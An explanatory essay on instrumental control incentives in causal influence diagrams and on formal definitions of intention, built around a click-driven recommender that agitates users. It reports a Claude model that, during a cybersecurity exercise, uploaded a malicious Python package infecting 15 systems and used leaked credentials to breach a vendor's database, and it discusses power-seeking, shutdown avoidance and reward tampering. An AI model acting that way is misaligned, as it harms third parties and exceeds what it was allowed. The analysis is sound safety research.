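# Instrumental control incentives in causal influence diagrams and what they show about harms caused by trained AI policies

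## What is a causal influence diagram, and what is it asked to show about harm?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent a decision, the utility that the decision-maker wants to increase, and other relevant factors. Its arrows show how these influence one another and what the decision-maker knows when choosing. AI safety researchers draw these diagrams for the tasks they give AI systems. They use them to tell whether a system that performed its task as well as possible might gain by influencing something in particular, such as a user's opinions or the system's off button. They call this an instrumental control incentive.

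When an AI system causes harm, the harm may be a means to the system's goal, in which case its contribution to that goal is part of why the system acts as it does. Or it may be a side effect, which the system causes but which is no part of the reason for its behaviour. Can a graph of the task settle which it was? Exact theorems exist for systems that solve their tasks perfectly, but it is much less clear how far they apply to trained systems, which seldom do so.

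An agent that needs the harm to achieve its goal has a reason to find another way to cause it when someone blocks the first, and it will probably get better at this as it becomes more capable. If the harm is only a side effect, the agent would do just as well without it, so a small penalty or a different tool may be enough to prevent it.

Power-seeking is the most discussed example of harm used as a means. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), describes the worry that agents with quite different goals might all seek more computing resources or try to avoid being shut down, because either would help them towards a wide range of final goals. A reckless agent may instead destroy many things it has no use for, and this damage is not necessarily smaller than harm used as a means. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024)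 points out that earlier work on incentives assumed side effects to be generally less harmful. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on one of the company's Claude models, does not make this assumption, and its threat model covers harmful actions whether the model intends the added risk or produces it as a side effect.

A single episode can contain both kinds of harm. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret string from a practice machine. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials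 leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and it found no goals beyond the assigned task. The break-in at the vendor looks like a step towards the secret string, while exposing the other 14 systems apparently didn't help the model. Whether the harm served the task is therefore a separate question for each outcome, and a diagram can treat it that way because each outcome can have its own node.

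### The parts of a diagram

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where people draw them to make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the behaviour of a machine learning system trained towards some objective. Most of the definitions below come from that paper.

The diagram is a directed graph without cycles, with three kinds of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as rectangles, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent what the agent tries to maximise. No arrow leaves a utility node, and if there are several, the agent's utility is the sum of their values. All the other variables are structure nodes. An arrow into a utility node or a structure node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that when the agent chooses, it knows the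 value of the variable the arrow starts from.

In one of the paper's examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school, so information links run from both into the decision, which is the predicted grade. Race is not an input, but in this imagined cohort it influences which high school a student attends. The diagram therefore has a path from race through high school to the prediction, so the prediction may still depend on race.

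A diagram with a single decision can represent supervised learning, where the decision is a prediction. It can also represent a long series of actions if one treats the choice of the whole strategy as the decision. Researchers now use causal influence diagrams for much more than studying incentives. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds on them to study how one might get an AI system to reveal what it knows, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists work that uses them to define deception, manipulation and reward tampering.

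### From the graph to a model

The graph shows which variables can affect which others, but not how strongly or whether the effect is positive or negative. A structural causal influence model adds this information. It gives every variable except the decision a function that computes the variable's value from its parents in the graph and one unmodelled factor, a random term that stands for everything the diagram leaves out. The model also includes a probability distribution over these factors, which are independent of one another. The factors are the only source of chance in the model, so their values and the decision together determine every other variable.

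The model doesn't specify a function for the decision, so the agent has to supply one, called a policy. A policy takes what the agent observes and returns a choice, and it can include a random factor so that the agent can randomise its choices. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility, and there may be more than one. Once the policy is specified, the model becomes an ordinary causal model, and we can calculate what happens under that policy.

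We can also calculate the effects of an intervention, written do(X = x), which replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. The new value can affect only variables downstream of X.

### A recommender with three kinds of post

Everitt and colleagues' other example is a system that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks during training. Its designers do not want it to get clicks by polarising the user. From here on, the running example is a simplified version of this system, with invented numbers.

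The recommender makes one decision, D: it shows dull, helpful or provocative posts. It observes nothing beforehand, so the graph has no information links. Provocative posts, and only those, have three harmful consequences. They leave users with agitated opinions (O = 1), they lead to complaints (C = 1), and they cost users sleep (S = 1). With the other posts all three variables are 0. The utility U is the average number of clicks per user per day:

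U = h + 1.2·O − 0.3·C

Here h is the number of clicks the posts earn on their own merits. Agitation adds 1.2 clicks, complaints subtract 0.3, and lost sleep has no effect.

| Posts | h | O | C | S | Clicks (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Provocative | 1.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |

In the graph, an arrow runs from D straight to U, because posts earn some clicks by themselves. A second path, D → O → U, runs through agitation, and a third, D → C → U, runs through complaints. The last arrow is D → S, and S has no outgoing arrows. The unmodelled factors are constant in this example, so it involves no probabilities. The only optimal policy is to show provocative posts every time, which earns only 0.2 more clicks than showing helpful posts.

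That lead depends on the numbers. If agitation added only 0.5 clicks instead of 1.2, provocative posts would bring 1.5 clicks and the optimal policy would be to show helpful posts, even though the graph would be the same.

Suppose the recommender shows provocative posts, but something keeps users calm whatever they read. This intervention, do(O = 0), removes the effect of posts on opinions and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, so users still complain and lose sleep. Clicks fall from 2.2 to 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0. If we instead apply do(S = 0), so that everyone sleeps well, clicks stay at 2.2.

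### Why the arrows must be causal

Data alone do not determine which graph to draw. Carey illustrates this with a lawn whose sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler is on with a probability of 90%. Someone who transplants healthy grass onto the lawn learns nothing about the sprinkler, which is still on with a probability of 50%. The observations fit a graph with an arrow from sprinkler to grass as well as one with the arrow reversed, but only the first gives the right probability after the transplant. In a series of posts on causality and safe AI, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain that influence travels only forwards along a causal connection, although information can travel both ways.

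This problem is worse for the recommender. Agitation, complaints and lost sleep always occur together, so a log of posts, moods, sleep and clicks fits the formula above and a formula with S in place of O equally well. In the second formula, sleeplessness brings in the clicks and agitation has no effect on them. No policy could produce data that distinguishes the two accounts, however it mixed the three kinds of post. They differ only in what they predict about interventions. Calming the users would reduce clicks by 1.2 under the first account and wouldn't change them under the second. We therefore need to know which account is true to determine which harm gains the recommender clicks.

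*Agent Incentives* gives a simple example in its appendix. A variable X copies the decision D, and utility is X + D. Because X equals D, one can also write the utility as 2·D and leave out the arrow from X to utility. Older definitions of a causal influence diagram accept both graphs, since they require only that decisions cause the variables downstream of them. Everitt and colleagues require every arrow to be causal, because otherwise whether there is an incentive on X would depend on how someone chose to write the formula.

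Whoever draws the diagram needs to know a good deal to do this. Some of the knowledge is easy to get, because designers know what they put into an objective. The recommender's designers know that its objective counts clicks and not sleep. But someone has to study people to find out whether they click more when they are agitated.

Even with the right arrows and the right probabilities for every intervention, a diagram can leave counterfactual questions open. In a variant of Carey's lawn example, suppose that 90% of lawns need the sprinkler and the other 10% thrive only when dry. Or suppose that 80% need it, 10% thrive regardless and 10% die regardless. In both cases, 90% of lawns are healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off. But of the lawns that are healthy with the sprinkler on, none would have been healthy without it in the first case, while one in nine would have been in the second.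 The answer depends on the functions and the unmodelled factors, which is why the model contains them. The definition of an instrumental control incentive is also counterfactual. Carey concedes that experiments cannot in general settle such questions without untestable assumptions, since nobody can observe the same lawn both with and without the sprinkler. In the recommender example, the functions are given, so this difficulty does not arise.

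### The problem and the attempt to solve it

A causal influence diagram describes a problem, and a trained policy is one attempt to solve it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), the first paper on the method, traced incentives to the agent's goal and its environment. An analyst can therefore study incentives before anyone has built the system, and without understanding how it works internally. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because, given a causal graph, it yields what the agent has an incentive to do. What the agent does also depends on the learning algorithm and the available computing power, and an ordinary diagram of the task has no nodes for these.

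Developers already assess the incentives in a training problem separately from the trained model's behaviour. For the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview read through the company's training environments and score each one on, among other things, whether gaining power or resources would be a useful step towards high reward. No environment scored above 18 out of 100, excluding the 0.3% where the scoring failed and staff checked the environments themselves. This scoring assesses the training problem, much as a causal influence diagram does, though less formally. The report also says that a model might learn to seek power even if training had rewarded it only for benign outcomes, because habits of long-range planning could carry over into deployment. Anthropic therefore tested the trained model's behaviour as well.

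Three recommenders trained for clicks could learn different policies. One shows helpful posts because it never discovered that provocative ones get slightly more clicks. Another shows provocative posts but would stop if agitating users no longer increased clicks. The third also shows provocative posts, but it learned a different goal in training, such as getting long replies, and would keep showing them even if clicks fell. The second and third do the same harm today for different reasons, and the diagram of the click problem is the same for all three.

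## When does an optimal policy have an instrumental control incentive?

A trained recommender may pursue clicks badly or not at all, so it is easiest to start with one that solves the click problem perfectly. The question is then which variables matter for getting clicks because the recommender can influence them. Researchers have defined such variables in several ways since the 1980s, and the older definitions also included variables that the agent could not affect.

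### The wizard and the chess program

Shachter and Heckerman's *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2010) defines the value of control in decision analysis as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control some variable in the best possible way. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), which gave an algorithm for finding the optimal policy in an influence diagram.

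The decision-maker still makes the original decision, and the wizard's help may change which choice is best. On its own, the recommender gets at most 2.2 clicks. If a wizard agitated users whatever they read, the recommender would do best to show helpful posts, which would bring 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2 clicks. Control of agitation is therefore worth 1.0 click. A wizard who prevented all complaints would be worth 0.3 clicks, because provocative posts would then bring 2.5 clicks. Control of sleep is worth nothing because, by Shachter and Heckerman's analysis, the value of control is zero whenever the graph has no directed path from the variable to the decision-maker's utility.

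The wizard can change how the variable responds to its causes, as well as fix it at one value. Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe a program that recommends how much a user should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. Fixing the step count at one number would never help, since the count would then give the program no information. But better firmware would make the count more accurate and improve the recommendations, so the step count can still have a positive value of control.

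That paper introduced the term "intervention incentive" for a positive value of control. It deliberately avoided "control incentive" because its definition did not require that the agent be able to influence the variable within the model. Incentives were meant to predict what an agent does, so the paper considered that ability necessary for an incentive to control a variable.

A year later, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that intervention incentives overstate what shapes an agent's policy. A chess program, for example, always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, because that would win the game. But the program may have no move that makes the opponent resign, and in that case the incentive doesn't help us predict how it will play. An incentive to capture the opponent's queen is more informative, because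 the program can work towards that.

Carey and colleagues therefore required that the variable be useful and that the agent's decision be able to affect it. They called this a control incentive. In 2021, they and Pedro Ortega renamed it the instrumental control incentive, because controlling the variable is a means for the agent to gain utility.

The older concept, value of control, is still useful when the diagram may be incomplete. Everitt and colleagues mention that people have made a Super Mario game run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves, and an agent could in principle use such a trick to alter its own reward. A designer's diagram of the game would probably have no arrow for this. The reward mechanism would then have a high value of control but no instrumental control incentive, which is a reason to check whether the diagram should include the arrow.

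### The definition

The definition combines usefulness and ability in a single quantity, a nested counterfactual. X_d is the value that the variable X would take if the agent made some other decision d. U_{X_d} is the utility that results if X takes this value while the agent keeps its actual decision and everything else follows from that decision.

Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. Suppose the lecture is not online. The nested counterfactual is then how students would do in the test if it stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

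Calculating U_{X_d} takes two runs of the model with the same unmodelled factors. In the first run, the agent chooses d, which gives a value of X. In the second, the agent follows its actual policy, but X is set to its value from the first run, and the resulting utility is U_{X_d}. If the unmodelled factors vary, the utility is averaged over them.

In the 2021 paper, a decision problem has an instrumental control incentive on X in a decision context pa if, for every optimal policy,

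E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

The decision context pa is what the agent observes before it decides, and E is the expected value under the policy. Suppose the agent's decision affected everything else as it really does, but affected X as if the agent had decided differently. If expected utility would change, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

In their 2021 definition, Everitt and colleagues do not specify which alternative decision d they mean. The 2020 version states that one suitable d is enough, and the later definition only makes sense if we read it the same way. It cannot mean every d, because if d is the decision the agent makes anyway, X_d is just X and the two sides are equal. The versions also differ slightly in that the 2020 one lets the context vary from one optimal policy to another, whereas the 2021 one fixes the context first.

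The running example has only one decision context and one optimal policy, which is to show provocative posts. The following results use helpful posts as the alternative.

| Variable set to its value under helpful posts | Calculation | Clicks | Change from 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agitation (O = 0) | 1.3 + 0 − 0.3 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| Complaints (C = 0) | 1.3 + 1.2 − 0 | 2.5 | +0.3 |
| Lost sleep (S = 0) | 1.3 + 1.2 − 0.3 | 2.2 | 0 |

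The optimal policy has an incentive on agitation and on complaints, but not on lost sleep. Dull posts also leave all three variables at 0, so they would give the same numbers as helpful ones, and no other choice of d could produce an incentive on sleep. There is an incentive on complaints even though they reduce the recommender's clicks, because the definition requires only that utility change, in either direction.

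A problem can have an instrumental control incentive on agitation even if the optimal policy agitates no one. Suppose again that agitation adds only 0.5 clicks, so that helpful posts are optimal. If users read those posts in the agitated mood that provocative posts would cause, clicks would rise to 2.5. This change in utility establishes the incentive, although users stay calm under the optimal policy.

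### Reading it from the graph

All these calculations used the model's functions, which analysts often do not know. Analysts who know only the graph can use a theorem proved by Everitt and colleagues. A graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with this graph has the incentive.

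In the recommender's graph, agitation and complaints lie on such paths, but lost sleep does not. Clicks also meet the criterion because every such path ends at them, though this is obvious without a theorem, since the recommender is rewarded for clicks.

The test for value of control is looser, because the path need only start at the variable. The graph admits positive value of control for a variable if a directed path runs from it to a utility node after removing the information links that an optimal policy can ignore. Everitt and colleagues' diagram of a recommender has nodes for users' original opinions and for the system's model of those opinions. Both are upstream of clicks, so the graph admits positive value of control for both. But the recommender cannot change either by choosing posts, so the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on them.

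One of the theorem's two halves, called soundness, is that there is never an incentive without such a path. The path is absent only if no path leads from the decision to X or none leads from X to a utility node. If both existed, they could be joined to form one.

If no path leads from the decision to X, then neither X nor anything upstream of it has the decision as a parent. Once the unmodelled factors are fixed, each variable is determined by its parents, so X takes the same value whatever the agent chooses. X_d therefore equals X, and forcing X to take the value X_d changes nothing.

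Now suppose that no path leads from X to a utility node. X may still depend on the decision, as lost sleep does. But X isn't used to compute the utility, so we can set it to any value without changing the utility.

In both cases U_{X_d} equals U for every setting of the unmodelled factors, so their averages are equal in every context. The argument does not depend on the policy being optimal, so the equality also holds for imperfect policies.

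The other half, completeness, is that whenever there is such a path, some model with this graph has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this by building one:

1. Choose a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node U.
2. Let D be a choice between 0 and 1.
3. Let each later variable on the path copy the one before it.
4. Set all variables that are not on the path to 0, whatever their parents are.

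Each variable on the path copies the value of D, so U = D. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the alternative decision is 0, then X_d = 0, and the variables after X copy this 0 to U. Utility falls from 1 to 0, so the optimal policy has an instrumental control incentive on X.

For agitation, the construction gives a recommender whose posts either agitate users or don't, and whose utility is 1 if users are agitated and 0 otherwise. Complaints and lost sleep never occur. The graph still has direct arrows from D and C to U, but U does not depend directly on either.

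This model also shows that an instrumental control incentive differs from the value of control. The agent already gets the highest possible utility by itself, so a wizard who could set X would add no utility, yet there is an instrumental control incentive on X. The value of control measures what additional control would bring, whereas the incentive depends on what the agent's existing influence contributes. In the example of the resigning chess opponent, a wizard would add a lot of utility, but there is no incentive.

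Carey extends the theorem to sets of variables. A graph admits an incentive on a set if a path from the decision to a utility node passes through at least one variable in the set. Carey also considers problems with several decisions, where the incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. In Carey's example, an agent has to open a combination lock whose code is 9, 9. It has an incentive to control the second digit if it has set the first to 9, but not if it has set the first to 8, because the lock will then stay shut whatever it does next. One can still rule out an incentive at a given decision by treating the other decisions as ordinary variables and checking that there is no such path.

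### What a path leaves open

The criterion is conclusive only when there is no path. In that case, if the graph is correct, no choice of functions and probabilities will create an incentive. If there is a path, we know only that some model with this graph has the incentive, and that model may be very different from the real situation. Another model with the same graph may lack the incentive. For example, if agitation adds 0 clicks in the recommender model, the incentive on agitation disappears, although the path D → O → U remains.

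In the recommender example, an incentive that the graph admits is almost always present. Whether helpful or provocative posts are optimal, switching users' mood between calm and agitated changes clicks by the amount agitation adds, so there is an incentive unless that amount is exactly zero. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues suggested that something similar may hold in general, because a result by Meek (1995) could probably be adapted to incentives. Meek showed that if a graph allows two variables to be dependent, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions. In 2024, Carey still listed the general question as open.

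Such a result would be less useful than it sounds, because designers sometimes create the exceptions deliberately. In a proposal called utility indifference, an agent receives a compensating reward whenever someone tells it to shut down, and designers tune this reward so that the agent does equally well with or without the instruction. According to Carey, this removes the instrumental control incentive on the instruction. But the instruction still affects the agent's reward, so the path is still in the graph, and the incentive is absent only because the designers chose reward values that cancel out.

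Arrows do not show how strong an influence is, so the criterion would give the same result if agitation added only a thousandth of a click. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria don't help compare the strengths of different incentives. That comparison requires knowing the functions that relate the variables.

Even with the functions, it isn't obvious which number to use. In the table above, the recommender loses 1.2 clicks if users are calmed while it goes on showing provocative posts. But an optimal recommender that could no longer agitate anyone would switch to helpful posts and get 2.0 clicks, only 0.2 fewer than before. The nested counterfactual holds the decision fixed, so it measures how much the current policy relies on agitation, not how much the agent would lose if it could plan again. The smaller number is more relevant to someone who wants to change the recommender's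 behaviour, because a penalty of 0.3 clicks for agitating users would make helpful posts optimal, even though agitation contributes 1.2.

A path also does not show why an agent acts as it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention in terms of an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, given what it believes. The paper proves that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility, and for every graph with such a path there is a model in which the agent does so. The two concepts can differ in a particular model, but the graph alone is not enough to distinguish them.

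### Indirect effects and the trouble with measuring them

The quantity in the definition is what statisticians call a natural indirect effect. The term comes from mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment stays the same but the intermediate variable takes the value it would have under another treatment. If the treatment is the agent's decision and the outcome is utility, this is the difference between U_{X_d} and U. Carey and colleagues explain in a footnote that there is an incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision has a nonzero average natural indirect effect through X.

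If the recommender switches from provocative to helpful posts, clicks in the table fall by 0.2, from 2.2 to 2.0. We can split this change into three parts. The loss of agitation removes 1.2 clicks, the absence of complaints adds 0.3, and helpful posts directly attract 0.7 more clicks than provocative ones. These parts add up to −0.2 because the formula for clicks is a simple sum. If agitation made people click more on some posts than on others, the three parts generally would not add up to the total change.

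In the running example, all users react in the same way, so a company could measure these effects by showing provocative posts, keeping everyone calm and counting the clicks. Measuring them in a real recommender would be much harder if its users reacted differently.

Suppose that there are only two kinds of post: provocative posts, which agitate everyone, and helpful posts, which agitate half of the users. When shown provocative posts, half of the users make two extra clicks a day if they are agitated, while the other half click the same amount in any mood. With helpful posts, mood doesn't affect anyone's clicks. Suppose also that provocative posts get more clicks on average. In the nested counterfactual, each user sees provocative posts but has the mood that helpful posts would have produced in that user. Half of the users would then be calm, but these assumptions don't determine which half.

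If the calm users are those whose clicks depend on mood, average clicks fall by 1.0. If they are the other users, clicks do not fall, and there is no incentive on agitation. No experiment on posts and moods can distinguish the two populations, because in both, helpful posts agitate half of the users, and calming everyone who sees provocative posts reduces average clicks by 1.0. As in the example of the lawns and the sprinkler, the populations differ only in how the same user would react in two situations, but here that difference determines whether the incentive exists.

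Going further requires an assumption. If a user's mood after helpful posts is unrelated to how much that user's clicks depend on mood, half of the mood-dependent users would be calm and average clicks would fall by 0.5. A structural causal influence model includes this kind of assumption because its unmodelled factors are independent. If temperament affects both users' moods and their clicks, the model needs a node for temperament, and someone would have to measure it.

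Carey discusses a similar problem with a proposed training objective, the number of clicks users would give if the recommender had not changed their preferences. Experiments alone cannot establish this number either, because it combines outcomes from different counterfactual worlds. But Carey cites Carroll and colleagues (2022), who showed how to infer it under certain natural assumptions, by estimating users' preferences from gradual shifts in their behaviour over many interactions.

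Ruling out an incentive requires none of these measurements. When the path is missing, U_{X_d} and U are equal for each user, so the analyst doesn't need to tell users apart. An analyst who knows that no arrow leads from lost sleep to clicks can conclude, without experimenting on users, that there is no incentive on sleep.

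## Does the criterion separate harm used as a means from harm as a side effect?

The graphical criterion correctly handles side effects that have no path to the agent's objective. Lost sleep has no path to the recommender's clicks, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on it, even though everyone who sees provocative posts sleeps badly and the designers may know this.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* has an example with the same structure. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. In the graph, one path runs from Bob's decision through the insurance payment to his utility. Another runs from his decision to the car but doesn't continue to his utility. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.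 So he intends to get the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

This doesn't excuse Bob, because the paper's definition, like the graphical criterion, concerns only direct intent. The paper follows a legal distinction between direct intent, which requires that the person desire the outcome, and indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what the person directly intends. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths.

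*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that logics of intention tend to imply that agents intend all the side effects they foresee, when in fact they do not. It argues that even a recent theory built to avoid this "problem of side-effects" still has it. A causal diagram can more easily separate means from side effect in Bob's case, because the money and the car have separate nodes and only one of them leads to his utility.

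### When the side effect costs the agent something

The criterion has difficulty separating means from side effects when a side effect matters to the agent. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on complaints even though they reduce its clicks, because the definition counts a change in utility in either direction. But the complaints are a side effect, since the recommender shows provocative posts despite them.

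The same thing happens to Bob if he has to pay for Alice's car, because the graph then has an arrow from the car to his utility. Even if the insurance money still makes the fire worthwhile, Bob would be better off if the car survived, so his decision problem now has an instrumental control incentive on the car. This incentive appears even though he has more reason than before to want the car intact.

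This is a deduction from the inequality sign in the definition, not a published theorem, and some descriptions of the concept suggest otherwise. Everitt and colleagues' term "instrumental" suggests a gain. Carey at one point describes the incentive as showing that performance would decrease, although the formula in the thesis has the same inequality sign. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes the criterion more accurately, as whether optimal policies "would benefit (or suffer)" from gaining control over the variable.

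The incentive on complaints correctly shows that the recommender could gain by reducing them. If it could hide the complaint form, it would gain up to 0.3 clicks. Hiding the form might well be a harm used as a means, but it is a different harm from the one that leads users to complain.

Requiring that utility fall when the outcome is removed would exclude complaints, because removing them only raises clicks. But the revised definition would still include outcomes that help the agent a little without affecting what it does. Suppose tired users scroll for longer, so that lost sleep adds 0.05 clicks. Provocative posts would earn 2.25 clicks, or 2.2 if everyone slept well. Helpful posts earn 2.0, so the agent would choose provocative posts either way. To exclude such outcomes, a definition has to refer to what else the agent could have done.

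### Intention as a comparison between policies

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by such a comparison. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Carey writes the condition for a chosen policy π\*, a worse alternative π′ and a set of variables Z:

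E^π′[U_{Z_π\*}] ≥ E^π\*[U]

On the left, the agent follows the alternative policy, but the variables in Z take the values they would have had under the chosen policy. If this makes the alternative at least as good as the chosen policy, and no smaller set of variables would do so, the agent intends to influence the variables in Z. Carey calls this additive intent because the definition adds the chosen policy's influence on Z to the alternative.

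In the running example, the chosen policy shows provocative posts, which earn 2.2 clicks, and the natural alternative shows helpful ones.

| Outcome guaranteed in advance | Clicks from helpful posts | At least 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Agitation | 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2 | Yes |
| Complaints | 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7 | No |
| Lost sleep | 2.0 | No |
| Agitation and complaints | 2.0 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.9 | Yes, but agitation is enough |

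Under this definition, the recommender therefore intends to agitate users but does not intend the complaints or the lost sleep. The last row shows why the definition needs its minimality condition, which requires that no smaller set would do. Agitation and complaints together also make helpful posts the better choice, so without the condition, complaints would count as intended merely because they were listed with agitation.

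Testing one outcome at a time can miss what an agent intends, because agents often have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She would keep her money if giving brought her only one of these benefits. Suppose that any two would be enough. If she were going to get one benefit anyway, she would still give for the other two, so a test of one outcome at a time would find no intention. If she were going to get two anyway, she would keep her money. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair, so the definition counts all three as intended. Her donation also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, which the minimality condition excludes.

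However, the condition can exclude too much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies, which lowers utility by 1, to get good grades and a job, each worth 10. In their model, good grades lead to the job, so guaranteeing the grades makes studying pointless. By the definition, the student therefore does not intend to get the job. The problem disappears if the model adds a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, because the minimal set then consists of that feeling and the job.

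### What the comparison depends on

The result also depends on which alternatives we consider. Suppose the only other option were dull posts, which would earn fewer clicks than provocative ones even if the provocative posts left users calm. If agitation were guaranteed, dull posts would earn 1.2 clicks, still fewer than 2.2, so the recommender would not intend to agitate anyone.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the analyst choose which alternatives to compare an action with, and they use an example to show why doing nothing is not always enough. Someone can save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, save only George, or do nothing, and chooses to save George. Compared with doing nothing, the intention is just to save George. The wish to protect the shoes shows up only if the alternatives include saving Tom and Jim, which is the moral choice. For the recommender, the corresponding alternative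 is showing helpful posts, which is what its designers would want.

The two versions of the definition give different results if the alternatives include both dull and helpful posts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require only one alternative to become as good as the chosen policy, so they would count agitation as intended. Carey would not, because he requires the intent to be present relative to every alternative, and it is absent relative to dull posts.

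Carey also defines subtractive intent, which takes agitation away from the chosen policy instead of giving its benefit to the alternative. We then check whether the chosen policy does no better than the alternative. Without agitation, provocative posts earn 1.0 clicks, which is below the 2.0 of helpful posts. They earn 2.5 without complaints and 2.2 without lost sleep, both still above 2.0. The subtractive version therefore gives the same answers here as the additive one.

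This version is closer to the instrumental control incentive, because both start from the chosen policy and give a variable the value it would have had otherwise. Any change in utility is enough for an incentive, but subtractive intent requires utility to fall at least to the level of the alternative. That requirement excludes complaints, because utility rises without them, and the small bonus from lost sleep, because removing it lowers utility too little.

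The additive and subtractive versions agree in the running example because agitation adds the same number of clicks to any post. Suppose instead that it adds clicks only to provocative posts. Helpful posts would then earn 2.0 clicks even with agitation guaranteed, so there would be no additive intent. But provocative posts would still fall to 1.0 clicks without agitation, so there would be subtractive intent. The additive version therefore fails to detect that the recommender relies on agitating its users.

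The additive version can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose provocative posts earn 2.2 clicks whether or not users are agitated, while agitated users would click more on helpful posts. If agitation were guaranteed, the recommender would switch to helpful posts, so under the additive version it intends to agitate users, although it gains nothing from agitating them. Behavioural intention, which depends on whether the policy would change once an outcome is guaranteed, has the same two weaknesses. The subtractive question is better in both cases for judging whether a policy uses a harm as a means.

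### Intention depends on beliefs

An instrumental control incentive is a property of a decision problem as the diagram describes it, whereas these definitions assess an agent's intention in a model of what the agent believes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

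*The Reasons that Agents Act* adds a requirement that the agent believe it can affect the outcome. In one of its examples, a recommender earns utility when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which the system counts as watching but cannot influence. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, the particular outcome an agent intends is the best one it considers possible. If that outcome is a sleeping user, the recommender would intend the user to watch only in the cases where it had no effect. The newer definition guarantees an outcome only in circumstances where the policy made the difference, so it excludes the sleeping user.

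It also distinguishes between outcomes of the same variable. For example, a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies anyway. The surgeon intended to influence whether the patient lived, but it did not intend the death.

These definitions are hard to apply to a trained system because researchers can rarely read its beliefs directly. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the definition from *The Reasons that Agents Act* so that accidentally misleading someone does not count as deception. But it assesses intent from the design, by whether an algorithm was given its structure in order to cause a particular outcome. The developers' reasons are easier to investigate, although a trained policy may have acquired different ones.

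### Why the graph cannot tell them apart

Carey proves that intention and the instrumental control incentive have the same graphical criterion, in both the additive and the subtractive version. A path through an outcome to utility therefore does not show whether the outcome is a means or a side effect that lowers utility.

Suppose we swap the two numbers in the running example's formula, so that complaints add 1.2 clicks, perhaps because angry users come back to argue, and agitation subtracts 0.3. Provocative posts still get 2.2 clicks and the graph has the same arrows, but complaints are now the means and agitation is a side effect that reduces clicks. We need at least the sign of each effect to tell the means from the side effect, and its size to tell whether it decides the choice.

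The answer can also change with the choice of nodes. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The death is a side effect, because the diversion would save the five even if the side track were empty. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in this variant.

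Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that their definition's answer for the loop trolley case depends on how the case is modeled. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable represents both, the person intends the death. They consider the second model appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

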